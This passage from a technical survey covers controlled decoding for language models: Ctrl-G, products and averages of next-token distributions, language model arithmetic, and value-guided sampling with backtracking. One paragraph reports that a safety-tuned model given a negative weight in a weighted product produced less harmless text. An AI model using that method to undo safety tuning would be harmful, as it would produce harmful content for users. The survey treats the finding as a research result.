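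A hidden Markov model has h hidden states. At each step, it moves at random from one state to another and then draws a token from a distribution that depends only on the new state. The current state therefore contains everything the model uses to predict the rest of the text. Zhang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model on samples from the base model so that it imitates the base model. They train it only once, and it works for any constraint that a finite automaton can express.

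Let C(t, z, s) be the probability that the hidden Markov model completes a valid text when t tokens have been written, its hidden state is z and the automaton is in state s. Then

C(t, z, s) = Σ P(z′ | z) Σ P(v | z′) C(t + 1, z′, s′),

where the first sum runs over the next hidden states z′, the second runs over tokens v, and s′ is the automaton's state after reading v. At the maximum length, C is 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. The program computes all these values backwards from the end before generation starts. For texts of n tokens and an automaton with m transitions, the work grows in proportion to n × m × h².

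During generation, the program computes the probability of each hidden state given the prefix and averages C over these states to estimate V(xv) for each candidate token v. Ctrl-G then multiplies the base model's next-token probabilities by these estimates. In the two-token example, if the hidden Markov model estimated V as 0.2 after a and 0.45 after b, the first token would be a with probability 40%, which is closer to the correct 23.1% than masking's 60%.

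Even a poor hidden Markov model can't cause a constraint violation as long as it gives every token some probability in every state. Its estimate is then zero exactly when no valid completion fits in the remaining length, so errors affect only the relative probabilities of valid texts. In one example where the text had to end with "in the park", a masking tool wrote a garbled sentence and attached the phrase, while Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

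Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G with GPT2-large on writing sentences that contain three to five given concepts. They trained Ctrl-G's hidden Markov model, which had 32,768 states, on four million samples. All of Ctrl-G's sentences contained every concept, compared with 47% of FUDGE's. Ctrl-G also scored higher for similarity to human-written sentences, at 34.4 against 24.6.

Dang and colleagues extended this approach to nondeterministic automata, which can have several possible next states for the same token and are often much smaller. For their SQL grammar, the nondeterministic automaton had about 32,000 states, but the computer ran out of memory trying to build the deterministic version. But the extended method counts a text more than once if the automaton can accept it in several ways, so the completion probabilities are no longer exact even for the hidden Markov model.

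Their token rule is also different from Ctrl-G's. It takes a weighted geometric mean of the base model's next-token distribution and the hidden Markov model's distribution conditional on the constraint. On its own, this generally misses the target even if the hidden Markov model imitates the base model perfectly. They therefore run several samples in parallel and reweight them to correct the error. These are the percentages of correct SQL queries with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,024 hidden states:

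| Method | One sample | Four samples | Eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 59.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Mask that accounts for remaining length | 59.0 | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| Hidden Markov guidance | 56.2 | 67.9 | 69.1 |

With one sample and no correction, hidden Markov guidance was less accurate than an ordinary mask. With eight samples, it was only 0.1 points ahead of the mask that accounts for remaining length, so that mask alone achieved most of the gain over ordinary masking.

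On function calls, the method took 3.1 times as long as unconstrained generation when its hidden Markov model had 1,024 states, and 10.2 times as long with 16,384. With 16 samples, accuracy was 71.5% for the smaller model and 71.6% for the larger one, compared with 69.7% for ordinary masking. Dang and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't need a very accurate hidden Markov model, at least when several samples are available to correct its errors.

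The approximation loses any information about the prefix that the hidden states don't capture. For example, two prefixes that require different column names later in a query may give almost the same distribution over hidden states. The automaton is also limited because it can check brackets only up to a fixed depth, so a grammar with unlimited nesting must first be restricted to that depth.

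## Combining several guidance signals

Developers often want several properties at once, such as a reply that is polite, accurate and in valid JSON. The simplest approach is to score each token for each property and add the scores to the token's logit, which multiplies its probability by one factor per property. When the properties concern the finished text, this can fail completely, even if each score is exact on its own.

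### When multiplying forecasts is exact

Suppose two goals have text weights φ₁ and φ₂. Their product is again a non-negative number for every text, so it defines a joint target,

σ(y) ∝ p(y) φ₁(y) φ₂(y),

provided that the base model can write at least one text with positive weight under both goals. For two conditions, this is the base model's distribution conditional on meeting both. For two rewards, multiplying exp(r₁/β) by exp(r₂/β) gives exp((r₁ + r₂)/β), so the joint target is the target for the sum of the rewards.

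The exact token rule needs the joint prefix value V₁₂(x), the average of φ₁φ₂ over the base model's completions of x. Two separately trained classifiers supply only V₁(x) and V₂(x), the averages of each weight on its own. The difference is a covariance:

V₁₂(x) = V₁(x) V₂(x) + Cov(φ₁, φ₂ | x).

If the two properties are independent given the prefix, the covariance is zero and multiplying the forecasts is exact. For yes-or-no properties, the product equals the joint value only under independence. (The token rule would also be right if the product were off by the same factor for every candidate token, but nothing guarantees that.)

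In the two-token example, suppose the text must end in *a* and both tokens must be the same. Each goal alone has a prefix value of 0.1 after *a* and 0.5 after *b*.

| First token | Base probability | "Ends in a" | "Both the same" | Product | True joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Multiplying each token's model probability by both forecasts gives weights of 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for a and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 for b, so the text starts with b 94% of the time. But only aa meets both goals. After a, both goals require another a. After b, the token a breaks one goal and the token b breaks the other, so both tokens have weight zero and nothing can be sampled. Each classifier forecasts only how often its own goal succeeds, so the forecasts don't show whether the goals can be met together. Taking the square roots of the forecasts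 halves the strength of both signals, but the text still starts with b 77% of the time.

One remedy is to make the second forecast conditional on the first goal. V₁₂(x) equals V₁(x) times the probability that a completion meets the second goal, given that it meets the first. That probability is 1 after a and 0 after b, which gives the correct joint values. A classifier can learn this probability from texts that meet the first goal, but each new combination of goals needs its own classifier. For hard constraints, Ctrl-G can avoid the problem because a single automaton can check several conditions.

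### Products and averages of distributions

The signals can also be complete next-token distributions, for example from two models or from one model with two prompts. Multiplying the distributions keeps only the tokens that have nonzero probability in all of them, while averaging keeps any token that has nonzero probability in at least one. For example, if two distributions over three tokens are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), their product, rescaled to sum to 1, is (0, 1, 0), and their average is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25).

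Each operation solves a different optimisation problem, as Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) prove in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*. Let the distributions pᵢ have positive weights wᵢ that add up to one. The average Σ wᵢ pᵢ(v) minimises

Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ q),

and the weighted product, proportional to Π pᵢ(v)^wᵢ, minimises

Σ wᵢ KL(q ‖ pᵢ).

The proof for the product resembles the one for the general rule. If q* is the weighted product and N is its normaliser, the objective equals KL(q ‖ q*) − log N, which is smallest at q = q*. The direction of the divergence explains the zeros in the example. KL(q ‖ pᵢ) is infinite if q gives positive probability to a token that has zero probability under pᵢ, and KL(pᵢ ‖ q) is infinite if q gives zero probability to a token that has positive probability under pᵢ.

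An average of several models' distributions over finished texts is easy to sample exactly by choosing one model at random and letting it write the whole text. Averaging their next-token distributions is equivalent to choosing a model again at every token, so one model may finish a phrase that another began. A product is harder to sample because multiplying next-token distributions doesn't generally give the product of the distributions over finished texts, for the same reason that multiplying forecasts fails.

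### Token auctions

Dütting and colleagues study an auction in which several advertisers bid to influence one generated advertisement. Each advertiser has a language model, and the auction combines the models' next-token distributions with weights proportional to the bids. Whether it uses a product or an average of the distributions affects who pays.

A higher bid should move the result towards what the bidder wants. Dütting and colleagues make this precise by requiring that, as the bid rises, no token's probability moves further from the bidder's preferred value or crosses to the other side of it. The average always satisfies this condition, but the weighted product does not always do so. Suppose two advertisers prefer the distributions (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) over three tokens. If one advertiser raises its bid from zero to match the other's, the product becomes (0.556, 0.222,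 0.222), which moves the first token's probability away from the 0.5 that both want.

*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, restates the general result that the auction gives bidders the right incentives exactly when the combined distribution is monotone in the bids. Monotonicity also allows a version of the second-price auction. The program fixes the random number used for sampling and orders the tokens so that raising a bid can change the outcome only once. An advertiser pays nothing if a bid of zero would have produced the same token, and otherwise pays the lowest bid that changes the token.

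A demonstration used a version of Google's Bard with different prompts for two fictitious brands, Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort. With averaging, the advertisement mentioned both brands when the airline's share of the bids was from 0.4 to 0.75. With the product, it mentioned both only at shares of 0.45 and 0.5. When the brands were competitors, Beta Resort and Gamma Hotel, averaging produced a nonexistent "Gamma Resort" and "Beta Hotel". Switching models mid-name would explain this. The demonstration had only one text per setting, so it illustrates the method but does not measure its quality.

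The auction treats each advertiser's next-token distribution as its preference, on the grounds that language models don't plan ahead. But Blondel and colleagues' correspondence shows that these distributions can encode preferences about whole texts, and combining the distributions one token at a time can distort those preferences. These auctions openly produce advertising, unlike the hidden commercial steering that Camargo describes.

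### Language model arithmetic

*Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer et al., 2023) turns weighted products into a general notation for steering. A formula such as M + 0.5A − 0.2B stands for a weighted sum of log-probabilities from three models, or from one model with three prompts. The method divides this sum by the total of the weights, here 1.3, and applies softmax. The resulting distribution q minimises the sum of KL(q ‖ pᵢ) under the same weights, which can be negative as long as their total is positive.

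Dividing by the total weight matters when some weights are negative. In M − 0.6T, where T is the model with a prompt that encourages toxic text, the total is 0.4. The steered distribution is therefore proportional to p^2.5/p_T^1.5, which is stronger guidance than the p/p_T^0.6 it would be without the division. A classifier C adds nothing to the total, so M + C multiplies p by the classifier's output, as FUDGE does. To save time, Dekoninck and colleagues run the classifier only on the most probable tokens. For all other tokens, they use its score for the current prefix.

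The notation also includes a union, which takes the larger of the two probabilities for each token, and an intersection, which takes the smaller. Both then rescale the results to sum to 1. For the two three-token distributions above, the union gives each token 1/3 and the intersection gives (0, 1, 0).

A union can limit negative guidance to the tokens that a toxic prompt makes more probable. Consider the formula M − 0.96 union(T, M), where M is the model and T is the model with the toxic prompt. Tokens that are no more probable under T than under M keep their probabilities relative to one another. For every other token, dividing by the sum of the coefficients, 0.04, gives p(p/p_T)²⁴, where p and p_T are the token's probabilities under M and T. A token only 10% more probable under T then keeps about a tenth of its weight, so the formula acts almost like a mask.

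Dekoninck and colleagues tested these formulas on replies to 2,000 toxic messages from the forum 4chan. An outside service scored toxicity. Perplexity measures how surprising the replies are to the unsteered model, with lower values meaning less surprising. These are the results for Llama-2-13b:

| Formula | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| M (no steering) | 0.288 | 13.46 |
| M + C | 0.234 | 14.71 |
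| M − 0.6T | 0.208 | 12.73 |
| M − 0.96 union(T, M) | 0.201 | 11.08 |
| M − 0.96 union(T, M) + 0.04C | 0.172 | 11.40 |

The combination of union and classifier had the lowest toxicity in the table. The classifier's weight is only 0.04, but dividing by the total gives it the same strength as in M + C. GPT-4 compared replies from the combination and from M − 0.6T for toxicity and relevance, and it preferred the combination in 43% of cases and M − 0.6T in 35%.

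In a separate test on 1,000 instructions, Dekoninck and colleagues varied the weights of attributes such as formality and simplicity. For all but one attribute, its measured strength in the text rose roughly in line with its relative weight. This is evidence that changing the weights affects finished texts predictably, which the theorem does not cover because it concerns only the next token.

A formula with several terms normally needs one model call per term for every token. Dekoninck and colleagues reduce the number of calls by extending speculative decoding, using some terms to draft tokens and the others to check them later. For a formula with four terms, this cut the average from 4 calls per token to 1.44 and the time from 97 to 46 milliseconds.

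### The order of operations

Adding scores to logits gives the same result in any order, but many decoders also include operations that depend on the current probabilities, so their order can matter. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a mask forbids the first, and a top-k cut-off keeps two tokens. Masking first leaves the second and third tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 after renormalization, and the cut-off keeps both. Applying the cut-off first removes the third token, and the mask then removes the first, so only the second remains.

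Temperature causes a similar problem. Suppose token a has probability 0.6 and token b has 0.4, the guidance doubles b's weight, and the temperature is 0.5, which squares the weights. If the guidance comes first, squaring also turns its factor of 2 into 4, and b ends with a probability of 0.64. If the temperature comes first, the factor stays 2, and b ends with 0.47. Readers therefore need to know the order of the steps to interpret a published guidance strength.

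Masking before or after taking a weighted product gives the same result, but with averages the order can change the result. Suppose one model gives 0.9 to a forbidden token and 0.1 to a second token, while another model gives all its probability to a third. Averaging and then masking gives the second token 9%. Masking first raises the second token to 100% in the first model, and averaging then gives it 50%, because the first model keeps half the influence even though 90% of its probability was on a forbidden token.

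### Rewards and separately tuned models

Weighted products have a particular justification when each model comes from fine-tuning one base model on a different reward. With a KL penalty, the ideal tuned model for reward rᵢ is pᵢ(y) ∝ p(y) exp(rᵢ(y)/β). If the weights add up to one, then

Π pᵢ(y)^wᵢ ∝ p(y) exp( Σ wᵢ rᵢ(y)/β ),

which is the target for the weighted reward. A user can therefore change the balance between rewards without training another model. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) extends the derivation to weights with any total. If the total is L, the base model enters with exponent 1 − L. Using two tuned models at full strength, for example, gives p₁p₂/p. Without the division, the base model would count twice.

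Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, apply the weighted product to next-token distributions and take the most probable token. This only approximates the formula for finished texts, and they acknowledge that working token by token may reduce quality. By Hölder's inequality, the weighted product of separate prefix values is never smaller than the true joint value. The rule therefore overvalues tokens that can lead to texts good for one goal or the other, but to few that are good for both.

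The method combined three versions of Llama 2 7B, one tuned for helpfulness, one for harmlessness and one for humour. With the three weighted equally, its overall reward was 12.8% higher than that from averaging the models' parameters. When balancing harmlessness against humour, it performed worse than a model trained on the combined reward, but that approach takes much more computation because every new weighting of the objectives requires another training run.

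Shi and colleagues also combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and the other for general quality. The weights below are in that order:

| Model or weights | Coding | Arithmetic | Reasoning | Toxic outputs, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 41.7 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| Safety model | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
| General model | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
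| Weights 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 0.01 |
| Weights 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 0.58 |

The combination was worse at coding than any of its parts when the weights were nearly equal. Giving the coding model a weight of 0.75 made the combination better at coding than that model alone, but reduced its arithmetic performance. The derivation doesn't strictly cover this case, because models of different sizes can't share a base model.

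Giving a model a negative weight steers the output away from the goal that model was tuned for. In another experiment, raising the weight to 5 for a model tuned for better answers and lowering the weight to −4 for one tuned for safer answers reduced the harmlessness score from −8.26 to −14.88. Anyone with access to a safety-tuned model's probabilities may therefore be able to use them to produce harmful text.

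Rewards can also be combined by adding their value functions, which forecast mean reward. The rewards don't need to be independent, because the mean of a sum always equals the sum of the means. However, controlled decoding with the summed forecast still samples whole texts from the wrong distribution. In the two-goal example, give each goal a reward of 1 and set β = 0.2, so λ = 5. The total mean reward is 0.2 after a and 1 after b, so controlled decoding starts with b 97% of the time. The exact rule starts with a 96% of the time, because aa earns both rewards and no other text earns more than one.

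### Ensembles of whole texts

In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine models' probabilities for complete strings and sample approximately from the result using many weighted partial texts. They use a small experiment with GPT-2 to show why it matters whether probabilities are combined token by token or for complete strings. They wanted completions that suit both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and scored 200 candidates in two ways. One score multiplied the next-token probabilities under both prompts and rescaled at every step. The other multiplied the probabilities of complete strings and rescaled once.

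The token-level product gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." It favours words such as "a" because they are likely under both prompts, before it is clear whether the whole completion suits either one. Chan and colleagues compared both the string-level and token-level products with GPT-2's probabilities for completions of "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for the string-level product and 0.090 for the token-level product.

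They then compared four ways of combining two prompts for the same model: the minimum of the two string probabilities, their weighted product, their average and their maximum. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with ten partial texts in parallel and 100 examples per task:

| Method | Word sorting | SQL queries | JSON | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
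| Better prompt alone | 37.1 | 36.9 | 86.1 | 58.3 |
| Minimum | 43.2 | 42.4 | 89.7 | 57.2 |
| Product | 41.2 | 41.9 | 88.9 | 54.5 |
| Average | 37.5 | 39.3 | 86.9 | 49.7 |
| Maximum | 35.3 | 38.1 | 85.1 | 46.8 |

An exact average can't beat the better prompt, because its expected accuracy is the average of the two prompts' accuracies. (The averages for SQL and JSON are slightly above this limit, probably because ten partial texts leave sampling error.) A product can do better if the two sources make different mistakes. Suppose each source gives the right answer probability 0.4, and they put the remaining 0.6 on different wrong answers. The product then gives the right answer probability 1, while the average leaves it at 0.4. If both prefer the same wrong answer, the weighted product doesn't help.

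The gains also disappear when one source is much better. On arithmetic problems with Qwen2.5-7B, the two prompts scored 66.8% and 84.8% alone, and their product scored 77.2%. Sampling more accurately from the string-level product can help. On word sorting with Phi-4, the token-level product scored 26.2%, the same as the better prompt, and the string-level product scored 28.5%, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

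Combining signals slows generation considerably. On the JSON task, Llama took 0.33 seconds per answer alone, 1.93 seconds with a token-level combination and 4.62 seconds with ten partial texts. Combining models with different tokenizers requires working byte by byte, which took 76 to 155 seconds.

### Choosing weights when signals conflict

A weighted product can favour an output that no source favours. If two distributions are (0.98, 0.02, 0) and (0, 0.02, 0.98), their product puts all its probability on the middle token, to which each source gives only 2%. A low normaliser N is a sign of this conflict. With equal weights, N is 0.02 here, compared with 1 when the distributions are identical. The smallest average KL(q ‖ pᵢ) that any distribution q can achieve is −log N, which is 3.9 nats in this case. A program already computes N at every step, so it could use a very low value as a warning.

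Changing the weights doesn't help in this example, because each source assigns probability zero to the other's most likely token. Weights can't override a mask either, since no finite weight on another signal can restore a token with probability zero. When the signals only make tokens less likely, the weights determine how much each signal affects the result. They may come from a user's stated preferences, from bids, or from a search on test examples, though these examples may not resemble the prompts the system later receives.

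Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, compute new weights for the objectives during generation. Their method, RMOD, samples several candidates for the next block of text and estimates each one's mean future reward for every objective. It then finds the weights for which the best achievable trade-off between reward and KL divergence is worst, and keeps the candidate with the highest value under those weights. This shifts weight towards the objective that is doing worst.

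Suppose one block scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and an equally probable block scores 0.5 for both. With equal weights, the first block scores higher, at 0.55 to 0.50. The worst-case weights put all the weight on safety, so RMOD chooses the second block. In tests with up to ten objectives, Son and colleagues report that RMOD achieved higher worst-case rewards than the methods they compared it with.

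RMOD still requires judgement about weights, because it compares rewards from different models directly. If one reward model's scores run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 10, the first objective will usually appear to be doing worse. Choosing the scales therefore means deciding how much of one reward is worth a given amount of another.

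## How errors in guidance build up over a long text

A token rule needs a prefix value for every candidate token, and in practice a trained network or a rough formula estimates it. A small error in this value changes each next-token distribution only slightly. But the rule uses new estimates at every step, so the changes can add up over a long text and move the steered distribution far from the target. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse when this happens and how a sampler that can erase tokens prevents it.

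### A small error, repeated

Write V̂(x) for the estimate of the prefix value V(x). Suppose the estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth at every prefix:

1/(1 + ε) ≤ V̂(x)/V(x) ≤ 1 + ε.

The error is relative. With ε = 0.1, the estimate of a true value of 0.5 must lie between 0.455 and 0.55, and the estimate of a true value of 0.001 must lie between about 0.00091 and 0.0011.

To show how such errors add up, Rohatgi and colleagues use the three-letter model from the discussion of rejection sampling, in which a text of H letters must not contain c. Under the target, a and b are equally likely at every position. Now suppose the estimate is exact for every prefix except those ending in a, where it is too high by the factor 1 + ε. The token rule never chooses c, but it draws a with probability

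(1 + ε)/(2 + ε),

which is 0.524 for ε = 0.1.

The effect on a single letter is tiny. Over the whole text, the rule adds about εH/4 extra a's, while the number of a's under the target typically varies by only √H/2. The excess grows faster than the random variation, so longer texts make the bias easier to detect. The total variation distance from the target grows in proportion to ε√H until it approaches its maximum of 1. For ε = 0.1:

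| Length H | Average number of a's, target | Average number of a's, token rule | Standard deviation, target | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 523.8 | 15.8 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 |

Drawing more samples doesn't easily fix this. At 10,000 letters, half of the target's probability falls on texts in which at most half the letters are "a". The token rule makes each of these texts at least 85,000 times less probable than the target does.

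### An estimate that lags one step behind

In a second example, the base model writes H binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the text weight is exp(number of ones). Under the target distribution, each digit is 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%. Suppose the estimate for each prefix is the true value of the prefix one digit earlier. Estimates can lag in a similar way in practice, because a complete sentence or proof step is often easier to judge than half of one.

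Every estimate is within a factor of two of the truth. But the estimates for x0 and x1 both equal V(x), so the token rule leaves both digits at 50% and steering has no effect. The KL divergence from the target is 0.12 nats per digit, or 12 nats over 100 digits. One digit later, the estimates can be used to tell whether the previous digit was a good choice, but a token rule can no longer change it.

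### Estimates that agree with one another

In both examples, the estimates violate the recursion that true prefix values satisfy, V(x) = Σ p(v | x) V(xv). In the three-letter example with ε = 0.1, averaging the estimates one letter ahead gives 1.05 times the true value of x, but the estimate for x itself is 1.1 times the true value if x ends in a and equal to it if x ends in b.

If the estimates satisfy the recursion at every prefix, they are the exact prefix values of another goal, whose text weight for each finished text y is V̂(y). The token rule then samples that goal's target exactly, because the normalisers cancel along the text. The only remaining error is the difference between V̂(y) and φ(y), which enters once per text instead of once per token. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance is then at most √(2 log(1 + ε)) for texts of any length. For ε = 0.1, this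 bound is 0.44, and a direct calculation gives a tighter bound of ε/(2 + ε), or 0.048.

Consistent estimates can't keep favouring the token "a" without exceeding the error limit. In the example, the token rule makes a text of 100 a's about 105 times as probable as it is under the target. To have the same effect, consistent estimates would have to overstate that text's value by about the same factor, but the error model allows a factor of only 1.1.

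Guidance from the ratio of a tuned model to its own base model is consistent by construction. If p̃ is the tuned model's distribution, the implied estimates are

V̂(xv) = V̂(x) p̃(v | x)/p(v | x).

The values of the one-token extensions of x satisfy a recursion: their average over tokens drawn from p is V̂(x), because the tuned model's probabilities p̃(v | x) add up to one. At a guidance strength of one, the token rule reproduces the tuned model, so the result can be no better than that model, but steering adds no further error. A value network trained by regression, as in FUDGE, is not guaranteed to satisfy this recursion.

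Rohatgi and colleagues offer this as an explanation for an earlier result. In *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a small GPT-2 model to steer larger ones towards positive film reviews. Guiding each token with the ratio of tuned to untuned probabilities clearly raised the reward, while guiding it with a separately trained value network had little effect. For choosing among chunks of several tokens, the value network worked better.

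The explanation fits these experiments only loosely. The ratio was consistent with respect to the small model, not the larger models it steered, and the guidance strength wasn't fixed at one. The value network also predicted the mean reward rather than the soft value, which may partly explain its weakness at single tokens.

*Merge and Guide* (2025) reports contrary evidence. When several objectives had to be balanced, explicitly trained value models often guided better than ratios between tuned models and the base model. The model tuned for humour had trained unstably, and its ratio gave a noisy signal. Consistency stops an error from growing with length, but it can't correct a poorly tuned model.

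### A walk that can erase tokens

The remedy that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), works with inconsistent estimates too. Picture all prefixes as a tree. The prompt is the root, each prefix branches into its one-token extensions, and the finished texts are the leaves. A token rule only ever moves away from the root. VGB walks at random on the tree and can also go back. At a prefix x, each step works as follows:

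1. Give every extension xv the weight p(v | x) V̂(xv), as in the token rule.
2. Give the option of erasing the last token the weight V̂(x).
3. Divide all the weights by their sum and draw one of these moves.

At the prompt there is nothing to erase, and at a finished text erasing is the only move. For finished texts, V̂(y) is the exact text weight φ(y) if the program can compute it. After a fixed number of steps, the program returns the current text if it is finished and otherwise starts again. (The version in the proofs also stays where it is with probability 1/2 at each step, which guarantees that the walk settles into a stable long-run distribution.)

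With exact values, the weights of the extensions add up to V(x), so the walk is equally likely to add a token or erase one. Errors in the estimates shift this balance in a useful way. In the lagging example, the walk still adds 0 and 1 equally often, but at the next step it erases a 0 with probability 65% and a 1 with probability 41%.

At every prefix, VGB chooses among the links in proportion to their weights. The link between x and xv has weight p(xv) V̂(xv), where p(xv) is the base model's probability of the whole prefix xv. Such a walk is known to spend time at each point in proportion to the total weight of the links there. A finished text y has only one link, with weight p(y)φ(y). In the long run, the walk therefore visits finished texts in exactly the target's proportions, even if the values of unfinished prefixes are wrong, as long as those values are positive wherever the true values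 are.

The two-token example, where the text must end in a, shows this with very poor estimates. A mask in effect sets V̂ to 1 after either first token, although the true values are 0.1 and 0.5. These are the shares of time that VGB spends at each point:

| Point on the tree | With V̂ = 1 | With exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 39.7% | 25.0% |
| a | 26.2% | 11.5% |
| b | 23.8% | 38.5% |
| aa | 2.4% | 5.8% |
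| ba | 7.9% | 19.2% |

In both columns, aa accounts for 23.1% of the time the walk spends at finished texts, which matches the target. Masking alone produces aa 60% of the time. The poor estimates only make sampling slower, since the walk is at a finished text 10% of the time instead of 25%.

### What VGB guarantees and what it costs

The walk could take a long time to reach these proportions if it got stuck in one branch of the tree. With exact values, the recursion gives every level of a branch the same total weight. A branch at most H levels deep therefore has at most about H times the weight of the link that leads out of it, and errors in V̂ raise this ratio by at most a factor of (1 + ε)². From this, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a run of about

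H² (1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ)

steps, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors, brings the finished texts within a total variation distance δ of the target. More computation thus makes the distance as small as the user likes, which is impossible for the token rule with the same estimates. The proof assumes exact text weights. If these are also estimates, within a factor κ of the truth, the limiting distribution gives each finished text a probability within a factor κ² of the correct one, again at any length.

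A run ends at a finished text with a probability of at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), so the program may need on the order of H runs, or about H³ steps in total. Making the walk stay longer at finished texts reduces this to about H². For a text of 1,000 tokens, that is still about a million steps, compared with 1,000 for the token rule. Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that algorithms of this kind can't do better than H². With exact values, the length of the text rises and falls like a running score in coin tossing, which takes about H² tosses to move a distance of H.

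VGB generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. They used it to turn rough counts of the solutions to a problem into nearly unbiased samples of those solutions. If the base model is uniform and each text has weight 1 if it is a solution and 0 otherwise, a prefix's value is the number of solutions that begin with it, divided by the number of its possible completions.

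Training can rarely guarantee accuracy at every single prefix, so a second theorem assumes less. At each length, it requires only that the averages of V̂/V and V/V̂, taken over prefixes drawn from the target, are at most 1 + ε. It also allows estimated text weights. The conclusion is weaker too. Apart from texts with a total target probability of at most δ, no text is more than

48H(1 + ε)²/δ

times less probable under VGB than under the target. With H = 100 and ε = δ = 0.1, this factor is about 58,000, and the required number of steps grows as H⁵/δ⁴, so the theorem promises little in practice. Its significance is that the factor grows only in proportion to H, whereas in both of the earlier examples the token rule's shortfall grows exponentially.

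Even this condition is stronger than what regression normally provides, which is a small average difference between V̂ and V over the base model's own texts. Suppose the base model writes 100 random binary digits and only one string has positive weight. An estimate that is zero for the first 50 digits and exact afterwards is never off by more than 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, but it gives a sampler no information about the right branch until the sampler has found the first 51 digits by chance. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a small relative error, averaged over the base model's texts, isn't enough either, because the target may favour prefixes that the base model almost never writes.

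They do give one partial repair. If the difference at every prefix is at most ε times the normaliser Z, adding εZ to every estimate satisfies the second theorem's condition, with 2ε in place of ε. This requires the value of Z.

*VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends the walk to models that fill in the tokens of a text in any order, where backtracking means masking a token again. This version also reaches the target quickly despite large relative errors in the estimates. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) builds a version for continuous data, where the exact final reward again determines the target, however inaccurate the intermediate estimates are. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB is a special case of a more general random process with rewinding. Guarantees of this kind are no longer limited to backtracking. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues,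 2026) proves one for particle methods such as sequential Monte Carlo.

### Experiments

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on tasks where each text either meets the goal or fails. For most tasks, they trained small networks on the base model's completions to predict the prefix values. To save time, they stopped VGB at the first finished text it reached, which makes the sampling inexact. In the two-token example with V̂ = 1, this raises the probability of aa from 23.1% to 29%.

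On the three-letter task with trained values and texts of 5 to 10 letters, VGB had a lower KL divergence from the target than the token rule, and its advantage grew with length. Another synthetic task reproduced the lagging estimate. The base model wrote binary digits in blocks of four or five, and the last digit of each block showed whether the sum of the others was odd. The goal was for that sum to be even in every block. The networks learned to read the last digit long before they could work out the sum one digit earlier, when the choice of digit could still change it. A token rule that guesses at each decisive digit gets ten blocks right about once in 1,000 attempts. After the earliest stages of training, VGB found valid strings faster than the token rule, and its advantage again grew with length.

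The balanced-bracket task used a small transformer trained on strings of 32 brackets, 80% of them square. The model had to complete an unusual opening of 16 round brackets. The table compares 3,000 completions per method. Block best-of-8 draws eight candidates for each token and keeps the one with the highest estimated value. The momentum version makes the walk less likely to reverse direction.

| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct completions |
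|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token rule | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Block best-of-8 | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

VGB was far more accurate than the token rule without losing variety, but it took 23 times as many steps. Block best-of-8 was slightly more accurate still, but lost nearly all its variety. Backtracking was useful well before the end of the string. The token rule's first mistake often came at the fourth to eighth of 17 positions, and the estimated values dropped soon afterwards.

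In a further test on 12 unusual openings, VGB and the token rule both had an exact check of the finished string. The test compared the positions of opening brackets in their outputs with those under the target distribution. The average error was 0.25 for VGB and 0.39 for the token rule, and VGB did better on all 12 openings. VGB with momentum did no better than the token rule. Rejection sampling, which follows the target exactly, took 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB, so VGB saves little over an exact method on strings this short.

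VGB can also correct a mask without any training. In one test, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e". Unaided, it succeeded in 6 of 10,000 attempts. The estimate was α raised to the number of tokens remaining, or zero if an "e" had already appeared. With this estimate, VGB erases the last token with probability α/(α + N(x)), where N(x) is the total base probability of the allowed next tokens. At α = 0.5, this is 36% when N(x) is 0.9 and 83% when N(x) is 0.1, so VGB tends to back out of the dead ends that distort masked text. For a wide range of α, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent than those from masking, and a larger Qwen model assigned them higher probability.

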